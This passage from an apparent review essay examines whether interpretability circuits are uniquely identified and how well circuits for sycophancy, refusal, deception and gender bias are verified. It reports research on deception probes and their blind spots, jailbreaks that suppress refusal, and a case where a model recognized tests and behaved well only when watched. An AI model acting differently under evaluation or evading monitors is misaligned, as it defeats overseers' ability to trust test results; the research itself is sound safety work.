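In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check for "A or B, but not both", or check separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

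The researchers first looked for circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit in which every neuron computed a logical step consistent with its activations. Next, they started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

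No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so it rules out few explanations. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. The counts also treat the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. But a larger network does not seem to remove the problem by itself. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

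### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Even causal abstraction, which makes specific predictions, depends heavily on how we map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the mapping is unrestricted.

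The main assumptions are that each layer's activations identify the input uniquely, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose new activations that make the network give that answer. Because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect match doesn't show whether the network also does.

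Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm determines the order of the names and then chooses between them. Pythia-410M starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer neural network as the mapping, the algorithm matched the model almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one from before training began.

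Simpler mappings were more informative. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Testing on new data also revealed the problem, because a learned mapping failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on new ones.

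### Different circuits, same mechanism

Researchers can also get different circuits without trying to. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied three kinds of variation in the results of edge attribution methods.

First, the circuit can change when a researcher draws a new sample of prompts from the same source. Some of this variation is avoidable noise. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the original, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in an edge's activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiplied each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step. The resulting circuits were at least as stable across samples, and often more so.

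Rewording the prompts has a larger effect. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, the circuits for different sentence templates formed two groups that shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since the task can be phrased in endless ways.

The third kind of variation, in faithfulness scores from one prompt to the next, is mostly harmless. The score is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so it can become extreme when the model's effect is tiny. If the full model shifts a probability by 0.01 and the circuit shifts it by 0.21, the ratio is 21, although the two differ by only 0.20.

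Circuits with few edges in common can still work the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC on five Pythia models to extract 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the words were. Circuits for rare words had more edges, and the circuits differed enough from one another to suggest separate mechanisms.

The researchers then tested each circuit on the other groups of words. Edges found for only one group also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between groups and found them interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use separate components for two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.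 The tests could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than one to three percentage points.

Makou and colleagues also found that many evaluations are too lenient to reveal such patterns. Researchers often keep every edge leaving a component if the circuit includes any one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the edges the search selected.

By this standard, the low overlap between templates does not show that GPT-2 small matches verbs to subjects in two different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that a model may use several mechanisms for what people call one task, because it tests whether circuits transfer between variants of a task. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other, and the indirect-object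 task had such pairs in all three models tested.

Even a stable core may not explain much about a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that many of the same components recur across examples of a task, but ablating them damages performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the original one. The first edge in the three-edge subgraph, from the input to the first MLP block, could easily be used across many tasks too.

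### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If many circuits can implement one algorithm, comparing the edges of two models' circuits is the wrong way to decide whether the models work alike. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

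Nobody can list every such model, so they approximate the test. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then ask whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. Each round makes this comparison once from each side and scores 1 for every yes. With $s$ for the total over $n$ rounds,

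$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two models are indistinguishable, about half the answers are yes, so $s/n$ and congruity are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built models that used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between models that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, although their representations could also differ for reasons unrelated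 to the task.

The method shows that algorithms can sometimes be told apart even when a behavior has more than one circuit. However, it needs a circuit from the start to decide which components are safe to alter. The definition also depends on which mappings count as implementing an algorithm. If every mapping counts, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that almost all algorithms for a task are equivalent.

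### Validation and identification

In statistics, data and stated assumptions identify a cause if they leave only one possible answer. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often report a validation score, such as faithfulness, as if it identified the cause. To conclude from a patch's effect that a particular circuit is the cause, a researcher must also assume that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway, and that the score measures the right behavior.

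They audited ten prominent papers and found that none had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three partly did so. In a further audit of 30 papers, two people again found no such section. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements were resolved.

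The audit is weaker evidence than the argument. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The coders of the other 30 saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could hardly tell whether a paper had a section on assumptions. A paper without such a section may also still have addressed the problem. The audit records no falsifiability test for *Interpretability in the Wild*, although that study tested whether its circuit was complete and reported that the circuit failed the hardest tests.

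The argument holds without the audit. Subgraphs A and B both have perfect accuracy, so researchers cannot use accuracy to identify either one as the cause. Lin and Liu recommend that researchers say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were wrong.

### What a defender of the mechanistic criterion can say

A defender can restrict the permitted mappings. Linear mappings avoid the triviality result, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do store some information that way. A defender can also require each variable in the algorithm to have its own separate part of the network. This helps because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal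 Meaning?* (2026) explains, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents a variable. But Méloux and colleagues required separate groups of neurons and still found 159 mappings, so this restriction does not guarantee a unique answer.

Requiring agreement at intermediate steps would also exclude some candidates, such as a subgraph that gives the right name while head 10.7 has the opposite of its usual effect. Comparing a circuit's internal activations with the intact model's is therefore worthwhile, but it isn't a complete solution either, because the mappings for XOR agreed at every intermediate variable.

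The most defensible reply is to claim that a circuit is one valid description of the behavior, not the only one. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes a similar view, accepting that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even when the mapping between them is very flexible. A good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. The flexible mapping that failed on unfamiliar names would not qualify, while a circuit that transfers to new wording would be a much better candidate. On this view, showing that a circuit can produce the behavior does not establish that nothing else in the model can, which needs separate evidence.

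## How well are the circuits behind safety-relevant behavior verified?

Researchers have shown that altering certain components or activations changes a model's behavior in cases of sycophancy, refusal, deception and gender bias. They know much less about how the components work, and much of the research on deception relies on signatures alone.

| Behavior | Strongest evidence | Main open question |
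|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Causal effect, with part of the mechanism tested | How later components use the user's opinion |
| Refusal | Causal effect, with the broad stages tested | How the model turns recognition of harm into a refusal |
| Deception | Signatures, plus a causal effect for lies told on instruction | Whether the features that detectors read cause deception |
| Gender bias | Causal effect | Whether researchers can remove stereotypes without damaging factual knowledge |

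Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious. They write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle important failures that behavioral tests miss.

### How a user's opinion changes the answer

A sycophantic model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) located a causal effect in a single layer by copying that layer's activations between prompts with and without a user's opinion. Copying from the prompt without the opinion to the prompt with it cut sycophancy in Llama by 36%, and copying the other way raised it to 47%.

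*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) narrowed the search to a small set of heads. These heads attend more to the user's disagreement just before the model answers a second time. Adding a chosen vector to their outputs (steering) made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer. The study treats the attention pattern as a correlation, not a full account of the model's decision.

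Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) come closest to verifying a mechanism in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions and kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

The researchers first looked for the layer at which the opinion takes effect. They patched the activations at the final token, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. As a control, they swapped the letters of two choices in a prompt with no opinion, which moved the right answer from (D) to (B). Here, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the final token several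 layers before the model retrieves an answer.

They then patched individual heads and found a few early ones that mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Patching the four strongest cut Llama's sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because of how the researchers chose the questions. A wrong opinion changed Llama's answers to 32.8% of the questions it reliably knew. Ablating one of these heads prevented up to 44% of the sycophantic errors and lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most 6 percentage points.

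Several follow-up tests concern what the heads carry:

- The user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same.
- None of the ten met both criteria for an induction head, so they are probably not just copying a letter from the prompt.
- The researchers moved each head's output into an unrelated question. This raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving the output of a late, answer-retrieving head did. The early heads therefore seem to pass on a pointer to the user's preferred choice, which means little outside its own prompt.

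The tests establish more than a causal effect, because they exclude some competing accounts of what the heads do. They still establish only part of a mechanism, since they do not show how the heads find the opinion or isolate the connections through which the later heads use it. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was also spread over more heads.

The account does not cover all sycophancy either. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most important heads were the same. Some of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. The evidence for this comes mainly from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations.

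### Heads that resist the user

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found heads with the opposite effect. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey measured how much each head's output differed between correct and incorrect user opinions, and then between true and false statements. The two sets of heads with the largest differences overlapped by 40% to 87%, compared with about one shared head expected by chance.

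Deleting the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that these heads detect false claims, and that a sycophantic model agrees despite detecting the error.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Pandey's heads track truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. If so, the two results are compatible. Removing heads that push the model toward the user's view would make it agree with the user less, while removing heads that help it resist would make it agree more. But Pandey's heads can't be the model's only record that a claim is false, since the model judged statements equally well without them.

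The evidence is also weaker for larger models. In 70-billion-parameter models, patching the shared heads still restored the behavior, but ablating them no longer had a clear effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy. A large change in behavior can also leave most of the associated components in place. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5% between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which differ only in their later training, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

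### A head that attention metrics missed

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, directly compared attention signatures with ablations. They had Gemma-2-9B play three sycophantic characters and a neutral one in 948 situations involving social pressure. One sycophantic character wanted harmony, another wanted approval and the third feared conflict. They computed six metrics for 96 heads in six layers, including how widely each head spread its attention and how much went to the character description. They then ablated each head.

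The metrics produced both false positives and false negatives. Head 26.12's attention changed more than any other head's when the model played a sycophant, but removing the head barely affected the output. None of the six metrics flagged head 30.7, which ranked as the head most specific to sycophancy in the ablations.

That ranking is less secure than it sounds. With $D$ for the change in the model's next-token probabilities, the researchers' measure was

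$$\text{specificity} = \frac{D(\text{head deleted})}{D(\text{head's output replaced with its average})}$$

Deleting head 30.7 changed the output 13 to 23 times as much as replacing the head's output with its average. This high ratio seems to mean that the average is a good substitute for the head's real output, although Jain and colleagues interpret it as a sign of the opposite. For example, if deleting a head changes the output by 0.020 and using its average changes it by only 0.001, the ratio is 20 because the average is an almost perfect substitute. Most of what the deletion removed may therefore be the same on every prompt. Deleting the head also disturbed the harmony-seeking character 2.34 times as much as the other two, which is better evidence that the head has a particular role.

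The heads that looked most important in isolation explain very little of what the full layer does. Ablating the ten strongest together had only 4.4% of the effect of removing the layer's entire output for the harmony-seeking character, 1.6% for the approval-seeking character, and 1.7% for the conflict-avoiding character.

The same was true of directions in the residual stream. Probes could tell the characters apart perfectly from layer 14 onward. Adding the main directions for the approval-seeking character to a neutral run reproduced 98% of its effect, but removing them from sycophantic runs had at most 7% of the effect of removing the layer's output. Probes can therefore read a representation, and adding it can produce a behavior, even when the model hardly depends on it.

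The study measured changes in token probabilities, so a head could score highly by affecting the model's wording without affecting whether it agrees. The prompts also told the model to play a people-pleaser, and the heads involved in playing that role may not be the ones that make an ordinary assistant give in.

### Is refusal one mechanism?

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. Removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. These results were strong evidence that the direction has a causal effect, but they did not show which components compute it or how later layers turn it into a refusal.

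*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later identified a cone containing infinitely many directions that can control refusal, rather than just one. This does not imply infinitely many mechanisms, because several directions can affect the same later computation. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this work, also describes a 2025 experiment that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

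*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions in three models for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

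Adding any of these directions still had much the same effect. The researchers built a test set on which Gemma-2-9B initially refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of both. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether it included a safety reason or a statement that the model was not human. This intervention can make a model refuse, but it bypasses the part of the mechanism that matters most for safety, the part that determines which prompts are refused.

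Removing the safety direction mostly stopped the model from refusing on safety grounds, but it still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in several other categories. Removing a direction derived from all 11 categories suppressed most refusals of every kind. Joad and colleagues infer that the categories share a core but also have parts of their own. They say they used these interventions to test whether the directions are relevant, not to establish causal mediation.

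### From recognizing harm to refusing

Other researchers have tried to locate the stages. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the chat model trained from it. They converted the residual stream $h$ into logits at each layer and compared a set of refusal words, $\mathcal{R}$, with a set of compliance words, $\mathcal{C}$:

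$$\text{refusal evidence}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z_r(h)$ is the logit of word $r$. The amount a component writes toward refusal is the change in this score when it adds its output.

In all 36 models, probes identified harmful prompts more easily from the outputs of attention layers than from those of MLP blocks. In all 18 chat models, MLP blocks contributed more than attention to the refusal evidence written selectively on harmful prompts. Chat training increased this writing in every base-chat pair and moved it to later layers. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP writing in base models and 64% in chat models. Chat training did not systematically make harmfulness easier to detect, so it seems mainly to teach models to act on a distinction they already represent.

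These measurements are only signatures, but Weng and colleagues also ran a causal test. They altered early attention outputs, which shifted the evidence for refusal, and then reset later components to their original values. Resetting the MLP blocks removed substantially more of the shift than resetting attention did. This supports a route from attention to the MLP blocks, but only at the level of whole layers, and it does not show what the blocks compute.

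*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) seems to give a conflicting account of how MLPs and attention heads contribute to refusal. It reports that MLP outputs point toward refusal on harmful and harmless prompts alike, and that attention heads supply most of the difference between the two. Differences in measurement may explain some of the conflict. That study used the angle between a component's output and the refusal direction, which ignores the output's size. This measure would miss the effect of an MLP block that points the same way on every prompt but writes more strongly on harmful ones.

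There is better agreement that recognizing harm is separate from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, at every layer of a multilingual model, the direction for harm was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal (cosine similarity of at most 0.10). The model detected harm across languages but refused unevenly.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested what information refusal depends on, using interchange interventions on 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3-7B. Swapping in more of the model's moral information had a growing effect on its moral judgments, but the effect on refusal leveled off after a single component representing harm. This is closer to a test of a mechanism, but in Llama-3.1-8B refusals depended on broader moral content, so the mechanism may vary between models.

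*SafeEvo* (2026) searched for complete refusal circuits in base models. The circuits it found contained less than 1% of the parameters and refused every harmful query in a new dataset, while the full models refused only 15% to 48%, so the circuits do not faithfully reproduce the models' behavior. A circuit that refused all queries would also score 100%, so the result means little without the refusal rate on harmless queries. The ablations are more convincing, because removing the circuits cut refusals of harmful queries to between 0% and 0.63%. This shows that refusal depends on these components, but not how they produce it.

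### What deception detectors detect

Most of the evidence on deception comes from probes meant to distinguish deceptive from honest behavior using a model's activations. Researchers usually report a probe's area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that it scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

*Rift* (2026) reports a perfect detection score of 1.0 in a bluffing game. The model knew the right answer and had to make the user believe something false, but it chose its own lie. Telling it to sound natural and avoid suspicion did not lower the score. However, the honest answers came from a cooperative task with different instructions, so the detector may be responding partly to the instruction to bluff, which would be absent when a model deceives someone unprompted.

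*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use tools. The best one, a probe for falsification, had an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected only 18.9%.

If 100 of 10,000 runs were deceptive and the 2% rate applied to whole runs, the probe would flag about 57 deceptive runs and 198 honest ones. It would probably do worse in practice, because a run contains many turns and each could trigger a false alarm.

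The experiment also shows that detecting a behavior can be far from explaining it. Gemini produced the runs, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe may well be useful for auditing, but it cannot have identified what caused Gemini to deceive, because it used none of Gemini's activations.

Detectors do not always transfer well to other kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception in Gemma 2 9B. The probe for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Many probes detected hoaxes and forgeries well, which suggests that the probes partly share a general signal of deceptive intent. The researchers say it is unclear whether their probes would work on agents that plan and use tools. Pandey's probes, trained on examples of sycophancy,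 scored 0.83 to 0.85 on lying in three models but only 0.61 in the smallest. Pandey considers this too weak for a deployed monitor.

Pandey also provides causal evidence, though for a narrow kind of lying in which the prompt tells the model to assert something false. In Phi-4, patching connections from the shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the difference between the two conditions, while patching connections from other heads restored almost none. The shared heads therefore affect whether a model states a falsehood on request. Pandey's "factual lying" task is further from deception, since it only compares how the model processes true and false statements.

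A model instructed to lie may not use the same components as one that misleads a user to reach its own goal. A feature can predict deception with a high AUROC without causing it, because the feature might represent that a statement is false or that the situation is adversarial, whether or not the model deceives. To show that the feature causes deception, researchers would have to alter it in the deceiving model and find that the model becomes more honest without simply becoming less capable.

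### Gender bias and knowledge of gender

A model relies on a stereotype when it continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", but on the word's meaning when it continues "The sister is nice, isn't" the same way. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a benchmark that separates the two behaviors. They then used EAP-IG to look for the circuits behind each in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, selecting the smallest circuits that recovered at least 80% of the model's behavior.

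The circuits for stereotypes and for factual gender overlapped heavily, and each could do much of the other's task. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from a stereotype fully recovered the model's performance at inferring gender from a pronoun (faithfulness of 1.0).

Some of this overlap is expected because both tasks end in a choice between the same gendered words. Circuits also transferred somewhat better between tasks with the same kind of answer. Veloso and Schütze found that circuits for predicting gender had an average faithfulness of 77.2% on other gender-prediction tasks, compared with 72.9% on pronoun tasks. The shared edges may mostly produce the answer, and the model may distinguish stereotypes from facts earlier or in a way that edges do not show.

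The practical question is whether researchers can remove only the bias. Veloso and Schütze ranked individual neurons in the MLP blocks by their estimated contribution to stereotyped predictions and set the highest-ranked neurons to zero. The table gives the average probability that Llama assigned to the expected gender, out of the expected, opposite and neutral options.

| Neurons removed | Stereotype prompts | Factual prompts |
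|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Top 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| Top 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |

Removing 50 neurons reduced stereotyping on the stereotype prompts but also made the model less reliable about facts. Most of the probability lost on the stereotype prompts went to neutral words such as "they" and "person", whose share rose from 3.4% to 29.2%. Before the ablation, the model preferred the correct gender on every factual prompt. Afterward, it preferred the opposite gender on 5.5% of them and a neutral word on another 4.9%.

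A benchmark that contains only stereotypes would show the improvement but not the damage. Veloso and Schütze therefore warn against using neuron ablation alone to remove bias. Their results support the claim that these neurons affect stereotyped predictions, but not that the neurons are a separate mechanism for bias.

The results also don't show that bias and factual knowledge are inseparable, because two kinds of information can pass through the same components in different directions. In sycophancy, Pandey found that heads that respond to factual errors also respond to matters of opinion, but write the two in nearly perpendicular directions. If gender works similarly, intervening on one direction might reduce stereotyping with less damage than deleting whole neurons. The mechanism could also differ between models. In the middle layers, the edges common to all the gender tasks ran mostly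 through attention heads in Llama and between MLP blocks in Olmo.

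## Which criterion should a safety claim rest on?

The right criterion depends on the claim. A signature is enough for a detector that only has to recognize a behavior on kinds of input researchers have already tested. To show that a component causes a behavior, researchers have to intervene on that component. Claims that a behavior is absent or has been removed depend mostly on how hard people have tried to produce it. Knowing the mechanism helps most when the model will face conditions that nobody can test in advance.

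| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Failure that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A detector flags the behavior on known kinds of input | Its detection and false-alarm rates on held-out examples of those kinds, at the threshold it will use | Clearly worse rates on new examples of the same kinds |
| A component causes the behavior | Altering it changes the behavior more than altering comparable random components does, and the result holds under a second kind of replacement | The effect disappears under the second replacement, or random components match it |
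| Removing the component removes the behavior | Without the component, the behavior stays away in the model's full answers, on new prompts and under deliberate attempts to bring it back | The behavior returns by any route |
| The behavior is absent | No cases in a large sample that resembles real use, none under deliberate attempts to elicit it, and evidence that the model acts the same when it recognizes a test | One confirmed case |
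| The result will hold in new conditions | A stated reason to expect it, such as a verified mechanism, and correct predictions in conditions unlike the original ones | A wrong prediction in a condition that the claim covers |

These minimums are a judgment, not an agreed standard. A mechanism appears only in the last row, as one possible reason. The removal and absence claims need evidence from the model's outputs, no matter how much researchers know about its internals.

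### Reading twenty heads and removing them

Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads and relies on 20 of them to produce a harmful behavior. A researcher selects 20 heads by a signature, and 12 of those are among the 20 that matter. Two unrelated lists would almost never share so many, so the signature is clearly related to the behavior. But the other eight selected heads contribute nothing to the behavior, and the researcher has missed eight heads that contribute to it.

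A detector that reads the selected heads only has to tell harmful runs from harmless ones. Suppose it averages one reading from each head, and each reading varies with a standard deviation of 1 among runs of the same kind. Let $d_h$ be how much higher head $h$ reads on harmful runs, and $k$ the number of heads. If the variation is normal and independent between heads, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_h d_h}{\sqrt{2k}}\right)$$

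where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Say the 12 shared heads each read 0.8 higher on harmful runs, and the other eight carry no information. The sum is 9.6, and the AUROC is $\Phi(9.6/\sqrt{40})$, or about 0.94. A trained probe could learn to ignore the eight useless heads, which would raise it to about 0.975. Those eight heads may even help, because a head can carry information about a behavior without contributing to it. Real heads share some of their variation, so the true figures would probably be lower, but the detector could still be useful.

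Ablating the same 20 selected heads gives a much worse result. Suppose the 20 heads that matter each add 0.2 to the logit of a harmful answer relative to a refusal, and nothing else favors either one. The total is 4, so the model gives the harmful answer 98% of the time. The selected heads include only 12 of the heads that matter, so ablating them subtracts 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 and leaves 1.6. The model still gives the harmful answer 83% of the time.

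That experiment supports the claim that the selected heads include some causes of the behavior, but it refutes the claim that removing them eliminates it. If the remaining eight heads could produce the behavior alone, or backup components took over, the rate might not fall at all. If the model needed all 20 heads in sequence, removing 12 would stop the behavior on these prompts. The overlap between the two lists can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to run the model without the selected heads and read its output.

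A complete list of the 20 heads would not be enough to support a safety claim either. The researcher found them by intervening on the intact model with particular prompts, and other components may produce the same behavior only once those heads are removed or someone rewords the request.

Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction more abstractly. They propose that when several descriptions of what a model's activations represent fit the same measurements, the task determines how much the ambiguity matters. For a yes-or-no classifier, two descriptions are interchangeable if one is a stretched, rotated or shifted version of the other, because a flat boundary between the two classes stays flat. Steering needs a description that keeps the dimensions for one concept separate from the rest, and editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying each element. They leave open how precisely the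 description must be identified for each task in practice, but the ordering fits the example, in which detection can tolerate mistakes that removal cannot.

### The case for testing behavior

The harm that people want to prevent is behavioral. A false answer misleads a user whichever attention heads produced it, and the harm in Chan's example of an AI that seizes power likewise doesn't depend on which components caused it. An account of the internals is useful for safety only if it helps somebody predict, detect or change what the model does, and checking whether it helps requires observing the model's behavior.

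Behavioral evidence is also easier to check. To validate a detector, a researcher runs it on held-out labeled examples and counts the mistakes. Anyone can repeat the test without agreeing on what the heads are for. Researchers rarely know the full mechanism behind a behavior. The standard account of induction is incomplete even in a very small model, and for refusal and sycophancy, researchers have tested only parts of a mechanism. If every safety claim required a verified circuit, developers could make almost none about the models they now release.

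Output tests are weakest for claims of absence. If a behavior occurs in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the tests leave reasonably plausible:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 failures in a million conversations. This bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when tested.

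The second assumption failed in Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%, revealing misaligned behavior that more tests of the original kind would have missed.

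Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Likewise, what researchers can learn about a model depends on the interactions they try.

The case counts against relying on outputs alone, but it doesn't show that the mechanistic criterion is the right one. Lindsey's team made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding can be enough, which seems right for exposing a bad test. They also point out that it is hard to verify that such an intervention worked by suppressing evaluation awareness rather than producing the misbehavior as a side effect. Adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions would help check this. The 8% is a good reason to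 distrust the 0%, but it doesn't measure how often the unaltered model would misbehave in ordinary use.

### When the inputs or the training change

A detector that passes its tests can fail later even though neither the detector nor the model has changed. Suppose a deception detector really responds to an instruction to deceive. It flags 98% of the runs that contain one and 2% of those that do not. With $D$ for deception and $Z$ for the instruction, its detection rate is

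$$P(\text{flag} \mid D) = 0.98\,P(Z \mid D) + 0.02\,\big(1 - P(Z \mid D)\big)$$

If 95% of the deceptive runs in the test set contain an instruction to deceive, the detector catches 93% of the deceptive runs. If only 10% contain one in real use, because the model mostly deceives unprompted, the detector catches 12%. Held-out examples from the same test set would not reveal this problem, because the same proportion of their deceptive runs contain an instruction.

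Nanda and colleagues give a similar example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues cite observed failures, including edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that stop working on new kinds of data. They argue that researchers who identify the variable behind a result know which assumption to check and which failure to expect if it is wrong. In the earlier example, a researcher who knew what the detector responds to would check how often real deception follows an instruction.

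However, she could find the flaw without knowing how the model deceives, by building test cases in which instruction and deception vary separately. Some failures that people blame on not knowing the mechanism come from testing too narrow a range of inputs. Knowing the mechanism has a clearer advantage when the inputs that matter are hard to think of or produce.

Further training can also separate a signature from its cause. For example, many heads in the Pythia models lost their induction signature while taking on another function. Someone who monitored only the heads that Pandey linked to sycophancy would have missed most of the improvement between two versions of Llama 70B. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that training meant to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often changes their behavior only in narrow contexts.

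But training changes mechanisms as well as signatures. A model may stop using a verified circuit after further training, so researchers would have to repeat the interventions. The case for a mechanistic criterion is therefore stronger for new inputs to the same model than for a new model.

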